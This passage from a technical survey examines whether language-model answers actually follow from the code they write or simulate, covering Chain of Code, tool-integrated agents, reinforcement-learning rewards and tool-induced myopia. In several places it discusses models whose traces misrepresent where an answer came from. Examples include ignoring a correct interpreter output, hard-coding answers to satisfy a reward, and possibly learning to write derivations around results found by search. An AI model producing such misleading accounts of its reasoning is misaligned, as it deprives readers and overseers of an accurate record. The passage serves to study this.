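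This let them test whether a step uses only its stated inputs. They call such a step modular. Formally, if *f*<sub>i</sub> is the function in step *i*, *x*<sub>i</sub> its inputs and *y*<sub>i</sub> its output, the step is modular when

P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *f*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>) = P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | everything written before)

A real Python function has this property automatically, unless it reads some outside variable. A simulated one may not.

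Cohen and Cohen first tested a step that could not be modular. They removed the first input of `consistent_sports`, so that it had to compare two sports while receiving only one. Accuracy was 98.4%, against 97.4% for the intact version (three errors instead of five in 190 questions), when it should have dropped sharply. The model had evidently picked up the missing sport from the text above. The written call no longer accurately described what the output depended on, and neither the trace nor the accuracy showed this.

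They then ran the impaired step separately, with only its one input, and put the result back into the trace. The result now matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was still 97.4%. When the model wrote the rest of the trace, it often called `consistent_sports` a second time, with the earlier text available, and got the right result, a repair that accuracy alone would not have revealed. The average trace grew from 4.30 to 4.65 steps.

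This is the best evidence here that a simulated step can draw on text outside its inputs, and Chain of Code gives its simulator the same opportunity. It doesn't show that models usually do so. Cohen and Cohen applied the same test to 25 intact steps from 12 language tasks and found a significant change in only three, one of which might have had another cause. The other two came from a single task about translation errors. Among seven steps from procedural tasks, one clearly depended on other text, one probably did and three gave unclear results. The test can't prove that a step doesn't depend on other text. It also changes only one step at a time, so it would probably miss a small bias spread over many judgements.

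Program Trace Prompting also shows that Python contributes more than arithmetic to Chain of Code. Cohen and Cohen read the traces that led to wrong answers and found that in 22% of them no single step was clearly wrong. Instead, the model had called the steps in the wrong order or, most often, had copied a value from the wrong place. In one example, the first step returns soccer, but the next one receives rugby. This kind of copying error can't happen when Python stores a value and passes it to the next executed line.

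### Hiding the question from the simulator

The weakness comes from giving the simulator the question, so an obvious remedy is to withhold it. For the pepper, the system would send only `is_fruit("pepper")` and the type of value it expects. The model couldn't then adjust its answer to reach a total of 8, because nothing in the call would indicate that the results were being counted. A reader could also repeat the call to check whether the result was the same.

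Neither Li and colleagues nor Cohen and Cohen tested a version of Chain of Code that runs each simulated line in isolation, but Cohen and Cohen's single-step runs give some idea of how this would affect accuracy. They tested 16 kinds of step whose correct output a Python function could compute, such as swapping two objects or sorting a list. The model got these steps right 91.0% of the time when they were run alone, compared with 97.5% within a full trace. Part of the difference arose because the model tended to continue past the step and write the ones that might come next. Each isolated step also needs its own call to the model, and their traces averaged 11 or 12 steps.

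*Can Language Models Pretend Solvers?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect when the model has to simulate an entire solver. A model translated each problem from PrOntoQA, the true-or-false problems about invented creatures, into solver code. The researchers then asked a model to predict the result of running the code.

| Method on PrOntoQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model simulates the code without the question | 50.2% |
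| Logic-LM, which runs its code in a real solver | 61.0% |
| Chain-of-thought on the question, without code | 72.0% |
| Model simulates the code with the question | 75.8% |

The model did no better than chance without the question, but beat the real solver with it. This is suspicious because a perfect simulator would return whatever the solver returned, including wrong answers caused by bad translations. If the translations were the same in both cases, perfect simulation would have scored 61%, so the model must have departed from the code on at least 15% of the problems. Its score was also close to what it got from the question alone.

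Chen, Li and colleagues present the 75.8% as a strength because the model makes up for unreliable code. It is a strength for accuracy, but a reader who took the code as the reason for the answer would often have been wrong. Hiding the question showed how little the model was getting from the code.

The two experiments suggest that hiding the question works better for small judgements than for long simulations. It also requires the program to pass on any context a judgement needs. For example, `is_fruit("pepper")` doesn't specify whether a cook or a botanist is asking, so if the difference matters, the program has to include who is asking as another input.

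One of Li and colleagues' programs already comes close to this. It checks who "they" refers to in a sentence where a homeowner asks an inspector whether the house they had purchased was sound. The program writes out the sentence twice, once with each person in place of the pronoun, and passes each version to a separate simulated call. Python then compares the two verdicts and returns "ambiguous" unless exactly one reading makes sense. Each call contains all the information it needs, so hiding the original question should reduce accuracy very little.

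Hiding the question from the simulator would make Chain of Code roughly as faithful as Faithful Chain-of-Thought, where the model also has the question when it writes the program. Chain of Code would still be weaker because some of its values would come from a model's predictions instead of executed code.

### How accurately newer models simulate code

The models that Li and colleagues tested were bad at simulating Python. If newer models were nearly perfect at it, whole-program fallback would be safer than it was in 2022, though the design still wouldn't guarantee its answers. Benchmarks can measure this skill only on code that runs, because they need a real result to compare with the model's. They are therefore relevant to the lines that Python could run but the fallback gives to the model, and not to judgements like `is_fruit`.

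Models have become much better at simulating short programs. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) tested models on common list functions, such as binary search, each with one small change that altered its output, such as a plus replaced with a minus. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, from 2023, predicted the changed function's output correctly 37.3% of the time and gave the original function's output 54.0% of the time. A simulated step can also depart from the written code in this way, when the model relies on what such functions usually do. GPT-4o gave the original output 16.0% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini never did, and it got 99.9% right.

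Longer runs are still a problem. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 test cases built from Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult programming contests. Each case has one input that gives a shorter run and one that gives a longer run. Without tools, the models had to predict the final output for both inputs and, for the longer run, the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. The table shows the percentage of completed responses that were correct.

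| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are the closest to what a Chain of Code simulator produces, which is a program state. They are also a much harsher test, since the simulator normally handles one line at a time and one of these loops runs 1,002 times. The inputs, the code and the answer format all change between columns, so any of them could contribute to the drop. The table does show that a model that gets the output right on a short run may still be wrong about the variables on a longer one. A fallback that printed a full trace of states could therefore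 be unreliable in the part a reader would want to check. The reasoning setting also matters a great deal, so turning reasoning down to save money when simulating code is a large risk.

Other studies link accuracy to particular features of the code. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found that accuracy in predicting how loops behave fell from 41.1% on simpler programs to 20.2% on more complex ones. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), accuracy generally fell as a run passed through more if-then decisions, although Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not.

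Imitating a logic solver is even harder when the chain of deductions is long. Chen, Li and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted 85% of the results of short tutorial programs for Z3, a widely used solver, but at most 59% on problems taken mainly from industry. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, repeated the exercise with current models and Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. They kept the logic simple so that the only difficulty was length, with chains of up to 22 rules. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so the models never had to try one path and go back.

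All eight models were nearly perfect on short chains, but most were close to guessing beyond a depth of 10. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. As the chains grew, several models increasingly answered that the conclusion couldn't be proved, whether or not it could. A real Prolog interpreter took half a second on the largest programs.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave, which matter more for faithfulness. They had created each unprovable case by altering one necessary fact, so each had one correct explanation. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times but identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others it attributed the failure to a fact that the program supported, and in the rest it gave a vague proof or none. These figures come from another model's reading of summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, because OpenAI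 keeps the full text private. The researchers checked that reading by hand for a tenth of the problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full traces were available, did worse, identifying the right fact in 11% of its correct "unprovable" answers. A solver returns "unprovable" because it has failed to find a proof, but a model simulating one may give the same answer for some other reason.

Training can improve simulation. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models on written explanations of real program runs, then rewards them for predicting outputs. The models use this skill to check several of their own solutions and pick one, which is useful where running the code would be slow or expensive. But where Python is available, there is seldom a good reason to simulate a line that it can run. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested versions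 of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on problems that required long series of dependent steps. At a depth of 127, each got 3 out of 100 right without tools. At greater depth, accuracy was about 1% without tools and 88% with code execution.

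## Agents that alternate between writing text and running code

In Chain of Code, the model writes the whole program before any of it runs, so an unexpected result can't change the plan. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes some text and then some code, and bases its next step on the code's output. Alternating in this way lets the model explore a problem and correct its own programs, but the model writes the final answer itself, so no answer comes straight from the interpreter.

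### One problem through the loop

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, set out the loop as a short algorithm:

1. The model writes text, with the question and everything written so far in its input.
2. If the text contains a final answer in an agreed format, the system stops and returns that answer.
3. Otherwise the model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it.
4. The system adds the output to the model's input and goes back to the first step.

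A trace printed by Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, goes through the loop once. The problem asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117*i*)*z* + (96 + 144*i*)/*z*, where *z* is a complex number of absolute value 4. These numbers lie on a circle, so an angle θ is enough to specify each one. The model works out in text that the real part is 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ. It then recalls that *a* cos θ + *b* sin θ has a maximum of √(*a*² + *b*²), and writes a program using SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With its variables renamed, the program is:

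```
angle = sympy.symbols('angle', real=True)
formula = 324 * sympy.cos(angle) - 432 * sympy.sin(angle)
largest = sympy.sqrt(324**2 + 432**2)
print(largest)
```

The interpreter prints 540, and the model gives 540 as its answer, which is correct.

| Step | Produced by | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| From the problem to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ | Model, in text | None |
| The rule for the maximum | Model, in text | None |
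| From the text to the program | Model, in code | None |
| From the program to 540 | Interpreter | By construction |
| From 540 to the final answer | Model, in text | None |

Although the program has four lines, the guarantee covers only the square root, which is all the interpreter contributed. The program never uses `formula` after defining it, so it would print 540 even if that line contained a different expression. A program that evaluated the original expression at many angles would also have checked the derivation.

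Write *t* for each piece of text, *c* for each program and *o* for each output. Then

*o*<sub>i</sub> = run(*c*<sub>i</sub>)

*A* = model(*Q*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>, …)

Each output follows from its program, but the model predicts the final answer from the question and the whole trace. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a solver computed the answer without access to the question. Here the model has that access, so it can bypass the trace at the last step even when every program is right.

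Longer traces repeat the loop, often to check a result. In an example from *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model looks for the smallest prime *p* whose square divides some number of the form *n*⁴ + 1, and for the smallest such *n*. Its program returns 17 and 110. The model then runs a second program, which confirms that 289 (17²) divides 110⁴ + 1, and answers 110. The second program doesn't check that these are the smallest such numbers, so that part of the result still depends on the first program's search.

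### How ToRA learned the format

GPT-4 could follow the loop from a few examples in its prompt, but the open models of 2023 needed training, and no suitable solutions existed to train them on. Gou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve the training questions of GSM8K and MATH by alternating between text and code, with up to three rounds of code. If its first attempt at a question failed, they sampled ten more. This produced correct traces for 98.2% of the GSM8K questions and 83.1% of the MATH questions. They kept 16,000 of these traces.

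They then trained Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to imitate these traces. The models learned to predict each piece of text and code from everything before it, including the question and the interpreter's outputs, but did not learn to predict the outputs themselves.

Most questions had only one trace, so a model might learn only one way to solve each. Gou and colleagues added variety in a further stage called output space shaping. They sampled 64 new traces per question from the trained models and kept those that reached the right answer without code errors. Incorrect traces often start well and go wrong halfway, so the researchers also had a 34-billion-parameter teacher model try to complete each one correctly from its opening lines. Retraining on a selection of all these traces raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH.

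A comparison of three formats on MATH, without the shaping stage, tested what interleaving itself contributes. GPT-4 scored 42.5% with text only, 51.8% with programs only, and 61.6% with the two interleaved. With Llama 2 models trained on equal amounts of data in each format, interleaving beat text by 29.0 points and programs by 6.7. Running code therefore accounts for most of the gain over text alone in the weaker Llama 2 models, while about half of GPT-4's gain comes from adding text to the programs.

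Text helps most on problems that need derivation before computation. ToRA's 34-billion-parameter model scored 34.6% on precalculus, while a version that wrote only programs scored 15.8%. Some of that drop comes from the shaping stage, since the interleaved version scored 29.9% without it. In counting and probability, removing the text made almost no difference (41.4% and 40.7%). The interpreter does not check the derivations written in text.

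ToRA rarely used more than one round of code per problem, averaging 1.02. Gou and colleagues examined 100 of its failures on MATH and attributed 38 to incorrect reasoning, 21 to misread diagrams, and 28 to unsuitable tool use or code errors the model couldn't fix. In another 5, the model made up numbers or answers, sometimes while writing the final answer after the code had run.

### Learning when to call code

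A model trained by imitation calls code where its teacher did, which may not suit its own abilities. Newer agents learn by reinforcement. The model attempts each training problem several times, a checking program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Shang and colleagues give a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A common method, which they build on, then turns the reward *r*<sub>i</sub> of attempt *i* into an advantage:

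advantage<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, running code in four of the attempts. It gets three of the four attempts with code right, but only one of the four without. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts with code and −2 for those without. Training therefore pushes the model towards running code on problems like this one, although the reward doesn't depend on whether it runs code. On problems where text works better, training pushes the model towards text.

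Bai and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −1 to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. They raised the limit on code calls from two to four during training to keep the model from settling on one habit too early. The share of responses containing code rose from above 85% to nearly 100%. The share of programs that ran without errors rose for about 100 steps and then declined, even as accuracy improved. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model was revising its code more often, so its responses included more failed drafts.

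The interpreter's output is part of the trace, but the model didn't write it. In *VerlTool*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of training to six areas, including mathematics, database queries and software engineering. They note that learning from such output can destabilise training, so they exclude it from the update, as do Bai and colleagues. The model still reads the output but is not trained to write it.

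Some developers also pay for calling code. The reward of Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, is 1 for a right answer plus, if the response called code *N* times,

min(1, 0.1 + 0.01 × *N*)

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with no code calls and 1.4 with 30. A wrong answer earns no reward, regardless of the number of calls. During training, the share of responses that used code rose from 70% to 95%, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 27 to 31.

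*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) tried a similar bonus, a small reward for calling code early, and training collapsed. When every attempt at a problem is right, subtracting the mean reward cancels the reward for correctness and leaves only the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the bonus, so about half of the right answers get a negative advantage for calling code later than average. Lin and Xu solved this by adjusting the advantage directly and limiting the adjustment so that right answers always kept a positive advantage. AgentMath avoids this case because its training drops problems that every attempt gets right.

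Shang and colleagues avoided bonuses and penalties because a model may learn to collect them without reasoning better. The drawback is that a right answer earns full reward even if some of the code leading to it failed. Under ordinary training, about 10% of the code calls in one model's correct responses still had errors, and 15% in another's. The researchers reduced these errors by generating twice as many attempts as they needed and favouring, among the correct ones, those with fewer errors.

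### How much accuracy the interpreter adds

Few papers test the same model with and without an interpreter, and the existing comparisons differ in how many other factors they hold constant. The table gives percentage scores on two AIME competitions of 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Model and source | What differs | AIME 2024, text → code | AIME 2025, text → code |
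|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (Bai and colleagues) | Use of code when answering | 8.1 → 25.8 | 5.0 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation (Luo and colleagues) | Format of the same 20,000 examples | 57.1 → 60.5 | 49.2 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement (Luo and colleagues) | Format in both stages | 68.7 → 76.2 | 57.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-14B (Shang and colleagues) | Separate training projects | 50.4 → 80.6 | 42.9 → 69.8 |
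| OpenAI o3 (Luo and colleagues) | Access to tools | 91.6 → 95.2 | 88.9 → 98.4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini (Luo and colleagues) | Access to tools | 93.4 → 98.7 | 92.7 → 99.5 |

The two rows for Qwen3-8B are the most informative, because Luo and colleagues made the code examples by converting calculations in written solutions into programs. The interpreter added 3 or 4 points after imitation training and 8 to 10 after reinforcement learning. The version with code needed about 400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the text version took about 1,600 to reach its lower score.

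The 30-point gain for Qwen3-14B is much less convincing. The text score comes from another team's training run, and Qwen's own text-reasoning version of the model is level with the agent, scoring 79.3% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on AIME 2025. On these problems, then, more thorough training in text can make up for the lack of an interpreter. The agent's remaining advantage is its shorter responses, which used about 9,300 tokens (word fragments) each on AIME 2024, compared with 14,700 for Qwen's version.

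Token limits can also make text reasoning look less accurate than it is. Bai and colleagues measured 44.6% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-8B reasoning in text with at most 10,000 tokens. Lin and Xu allowed about 16,000 and measured 63.3%. Luo and colleagues list 76.0% for the same model, presumably with a higher limit. Lin and Xu also trained an agent from this model that scored 78.3% using code under their 16,000-token limit. That is 15 points above their own text result but only about 2 above the figure Luo and colleagues list.

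The gain also depends on the subject. In tests by Bai and colleagues, code helped substantially with algebra, number theory and combinatorics but hardly at all with geometry, where misunderstanding the figure makes the computation useless.

A model that has learned to rely on an interpreter does worse without it. When Bai and colleagues made their trained agent answer in text only, the share of problems it could solve in repeated attempts dropped sharply. They conclude that running code had become part of how the model works. The drop is also evidence about faithfulness, since removing the code's outputs would change little if the model didn't use them. But some of the drop may reflect a loss of skill at reasoning in text, and an overall drop doesn't show whether a particular answer used its code's output.

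AIME is now too easy to measure how much tools help the strongest models. In 2025, o4-mini with tools was already within 1.3 points of a perfect score on both competitions. More recent evidence suggests that the gain now depends on how much computation a problem needs. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent beats much larger text-only models, and that only the agent solves problems that depend on a long algorithmic search. Another model classified most of the agent's programs as exploration, such as working out small cases to find a pattern, and fewer as plain arithmetic. An extreme case is the long chains of dependent steps that versions of Sol and Opus almost never completed without tools but usually completed with code.

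### Why code widens the set of solvable problems

Lin and Xu offer a proof that an interpreter lets a model do things it can't do in text. They start from a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues about a model's support, which is the set of responses it has any chance of producing. Reinforcement learning on text alone can make some of these responses more likely, but it can't add new ones. Since a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, Lin and Xu count only responses whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

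One half of the proof is immediate. A model with an interpreter can produce every response that the same model could produce in text, simply by never calling the interpreter. For the other half, they imagine a problem that requires the value of a function whose outputs look random, as those of a cryptographic hash do. If the output is *m* bits long, a model without the function has to guess it, so

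P<sub>text</sub>(response) = P<sub>code</sub>(response) × 2<sup>−*m*</sup>

With 20 bits, the text model's chance is about a million times smaller. For a large enough *m*, the text model's chance falls below ε, while the chance with code stays above it.

A second argument, about length, matters more in practice, since few people need a language model to guess hashes. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write as code, but writing out the checks as text takes at least ten million. So for any limit on length, there is a problem size beyond which the model can run the method as code but can't carry it out in text.

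This theorem is about methods, and a problem may have more than one. One of Lin and Xu's traces concerns polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, drawn inside a circle of radius *a* + *b*. The question is for how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model reduces this in text to whether

*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

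has a solution with *x* between 0 and 1, other than ½. It then writes a program that tests all 10,000 pairs and prints 940. No model would write out 10,000 such tests in text, but it wouldn't have to. The left-hand side is a convex curve, and a few lines of reasoning about its values at 0, ½ and 1 give the same count.

The trace also shows the limits of the interpreter's guarantee. For each pair, the code checks whether the difference between the two sides of the equation changes sign between the ends of each half of the range. This would miss an equation with two solutions in the same half, and the model never rules that out. The interpreter guarantees only that 940 pairs pass the test. The test finds every polygon because the curve is convex, which the trace doesn't mention.

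Lin and Xu measured the effect with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. On 512 hard problems from Omni-MATH, their agent reached 51.3% with one attempt and 82.0% with 256, compared with 35.9% and 68.4% for the text model. With 256 attempts each, the agent alone solved 15.4% of the 512 problems, and the text model alone solved 1.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent had received extra training and the text model apparently had not. But earlier work found that such training mostly helps with the first attempt, so it is unlikely to explain the gap at 256.

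The advantage was largest on problems that a standard algorithm can solve. It was still about 9 points at 256 attempts on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated most abstract.

The two halves of the proof also bear on faithfulness. Because the agent can always respond as if it had no interpreter, the design doesn't guarantee that its answer depends on an output. But if the answer matches an output that is practically impossible to guess, it almost certainly came from that output. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the polygon agent took 940 from its program. The 540 in the earlier trace is much weaker evidence that the agent used its program's output, since a capable model can calculate √(324² + 432²) without running code.

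### What a reward for the right answer leaves out

Apart from AgentMath's bonus, the rewards described here depend only on whether *A* is right. Two responses with the same answer earn the same reward, even if the model took the answer from the interpreter in one and ignored the interpreter in favor of its own estimate in the other. All tokens in a response also share one advantage, so training doesn't distinguish the step that produced the answer from those that merely came before it.

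Training can still reward a model for ignoring the interpreter. Suppose the program for the 540 problem added the two numbers by mistake and printed 756. A model that followed the output would get no reward, while one that ignored it and wrote 540 would get full reward. Training therefore favours following the interpreter only to the extent that its output is more reliable than the model's own estimate. That is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it makes faithfulness depend on how good the model's programs are.

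Bai and colleagues tested their agent 16 times on each of 60 AIME problems, and 345 of its responses were correct. In 34.5% of the correct responses, the last program failed to run, so the model must have taken the answer from an earlier output or worked it out in text. Of the 615 incorrect responses, 36.0% contained only programs that ran. Bai and colleagues warn that a program that runs without errors can lead a model to stop checking too soon.

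A reward for the right answer doesn't require sound text either. In another trace from Lin and Xu, the task is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, at least one of two cubic equations has a root *a* + *bi* with |*b*| ≥ λ|*a*|. The model finds √3 in a special case without code. It then uses code to compute the roots for a few other coefficients, writes a general proof and correctly answers √3. But the proof treats *a* as positive, even though nearly all the complex roots the interpreter had just printed have a negative real part. The proof concludes that every non-real root of the first equation has a ratio |*b*|/|*a*| above √3, which is false. With *p* = 1, *q* = 1.5, *r* = 1.625 and *s* = 1.25, that equation has the roots −1 ± 0.5*i*, whose ratio is 0.5. In training, this response would get the same reward as one with a valid proof.

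Agents can reach similar accuracy while executing different amounts of their work as code. When Lin and Xu used their adjusted advantage to encourage early code, the first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't measurably change. Training that rewarded only the final answer would therefore have done little to favor either habit, although calling code earlier and more often gives a reader far more executed steps to inspect.

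AgentMath's bonus favours more execution, but it counts calls whether or not the answer relies on them. A designer cannot fix this by having the system print the last output as its answer, because in exploratory traces like the one about λ, the answer never appears in any output. Rewarding agreement between the answer and the last output would encourage models to hard-code answers, which CodeSteer's script was meant to detect.

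## Whether an agent's answer follows from the output of its code

Several studies since 2025 have found agents whose answers did not come from the output of their code, although a reader of the trace will usually assume they did. Some of these agents answered correctly after running code unrelated to the question.

The studies use words like "faithful" and "hallucination" for both dependence and justification. An answer depends on an output if the model would have answered differently had the output been different. An output justifies an answer if it gives good reason to believe the answer. Faithfulness is about dependence, but some of the studies measure only justification. The polygon agent's answer of 940 depended on its program's output but was weakly justified, because the agent never showed that its test was complete. A model that already knows an answer and runs a sound program to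 confirm it has good justification, but its answer didn't come from the program.

### Correct outputs that agents ignore

In one problem, *a* is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9, and the task is to find *a*². An agent calculates in text that the answer is 18, then writes a program to check this, and the program prints 17. The agent redoes its calculation in text, gets 18 again and gives that as its answer. The program was right, because the squared distance, *x*² + (½*x*² − 9)², is smallest when *x*² = 16, where it equals 17.

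Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, had a language model look for conflicts between an agent's reasoning and its tool's output in more than 32,000 cases. They report results for four open agents of 7 billion parameters, including the one that Bai and colleagues trained and one from *VerlTool*. Such conflicts appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong responses, and in more than half of them the agent kept to its own reasoning. Rejecting a correct output accounted for at least 15% of each agent's errors on each of four sets of mathematics problems.

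Those percentages are shares of errors, so the corresponding share of all problems depends on how often the agent is wrong. On MATH-500, where the agents got about 82% right, 15% of errors is just under 3% of all problems. On Minerva Math, where they got about 30% right, the same share of errors is about 10% of all problems.

The trace about the curve is fairly transparent. It includes the 17 and then the claim that the manual calculation was correct, so someone who reads all of it can see where the 18 came from. But the answer is not linked to any executed step.

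Xu and colleagues' remedy, adaptive tool trust calibration, needs no training. It rests on their observation that a model is less confident while writing code if the reasoning before it was incomplete or flawed. When the agent calls the interpreter, the system pauses it and computes a confidence score for the program,

*C* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

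where *n* is the number of tokens in the program and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position *i*. If *C* is at least 0.96, the system adds a sentence to the trace saying that the agent has great confidence in the code and should believe the result. If *C* is lower, the added sentence tells the agent to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. For the program about the curve, *C* was 0.974. With the added sentence in its trace, the agent concluded that it had made a mistake by hand and answered 17.

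The method raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight agents of 4 to 32 billion parameters. For the four 7-billion-parameter agents, Minerva Math alone accounted for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain. There was a substantial drop, though not to zero, in the proportion of errors in which an agent had ignored its code's correct output.

Averaging over a whole program makes the score a weak check on any single line. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and is certain of all but one, where it assigns equal probability to a plus and a minus. *C* is then 0.5<sup>1/100</sup>, or about 0.993, and the system instructs the agent to trust the result. The answer to the bakery problem depended on this choice of sign. A model can also misread a problem and write the wrong program with complete confidence.

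The remedy makes the answer more likely to follow from the code's output, but doesn't guarantee it, because the agent still writes the answer. It also makes the trace slightly less faithful, because the added sentences describe the agent's confidence in the first person, but the agent didn't write them.

### Searching for an answer instead of deriving it

A model can also use code in place of an argument. When asked for the smallest value of an expression, a model with a code interpreter may try many inputs and report the smallest result, whereas the same model without an interpreter would have derived the minimum. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call this tool-induced myopia in *From Proof to Program*. They don't apply the term to a model that uses code for a precise calculation and also gives the necessary derivation.

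They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python useful but not sufficient. They then ran seven commercial models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without the developer's own code interpreter. Besides accuracy, they used three measures of reasoning, all restricted to problems with a correct final answer:

- GPT-5 compared a model's solution with the tool to its solution without, in random order, and picked the one with fewer errors. It looked for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra.
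- GPT-5 also worked out what share of the steps in a reference solution were missing from the model's solution.
- A smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, scored the correctness of each step.

The table gives percentages for four of the seven models and the average of all seven.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with tool | GPT-5 preferred the solution without / with tool | Reference steps missing, without → with tool |
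|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 |
| Average of seven | 37.8 → 43.3 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that the interpreter raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, while the judge, GPT-5, preferred the reasoning of models without it up to 41.5% more often. These two figures come from different models. The accuracy gain is o4-mini's, and the judge, if anything, slightly preferred its solutions with the interpreter. The 41.5% (58.6 against 41.4) is GPT-4.1-mini's, whose accuracy fell. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest accuracy gain, and the judge clearly preferred its solutions with the interpreter. So the two models that gained the most accuracy don't show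 the trade-off on this measure.

The evidence from missing steps is more consistent, because the share rose for all seven models. But it rose by only 2.6 points on average, and the measure penalises valid solutions that take a different path from the reference. The step scores fell from 76.7 to 71.1 on average, but they are hard to trust across models, since GPT-4.1-mini's steps scored far above GPT-5's (93.0 against 57.5 without tools). Both measures may also have a selection effect. If each version's average covers only the problems that version solved, the version with the tool is scored on some harder problems.

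Solutions with more tool calls tended to have worse reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped solutions by whether the model had called the interpreter up to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, or more than 11 times. As the number of calls rose, the judge increasingly preferred the solution written without the tool, more reference steps were missing, and the step scores generally fell. Harder problems probably lead a model to run more code and are also harder to argue well, so the calls may not have caused all of this. Comparing two solutions to the same problem removes some but not all of that effect. With the tool, models also made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but more in logic and assumptions.

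In a manual review of 70 solutions that looked bad on every measure, ten from each model, 38 (54.3%) showed tool-induced myopia. Nearly half of the most suspicious solutions therefore didn't have the problem.

They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code as a hint and derive the solution by mathematics. GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was preference training on pairs of responses, which Somov and colleagues also tried. The preferred response in each pair came from the prompt with the added sentence. For the rejected one, GPT-4.1 rewrote part of the same solution so that it relied on tool outputs and skipped intermediate reasoning. Both responses had to have the same intermediate and final results, so the model couldn't learn to prefer a response for being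 correct.

After this training, GPT-5 chose the new solutions over the old ones 58.2% of the time, and missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a gain of about six problems in 1,000. The step score worsened from 85.9 to 83.3.

All of this concerns how well a solution justifies its answer, which is separate from faithfulness. A solution that reports a numerical search and gives its result may be a poor proof, but it is faithful because the search did produce the answer. Preference training could make traces less faithful, because it rewards a fuller argument for the same result. A model might still find the answer by search but learn to write a derivation around it. GPT-5 would then judge the trace to be better, and the trace would match more of the reference solution, but it would mislead readers about where the answer came from. None of the study's measures would detect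 this. A researcher could test for it by changing the interpreter's output and checking whether the derivation changes too.

### Evidence folded into a wrong answer

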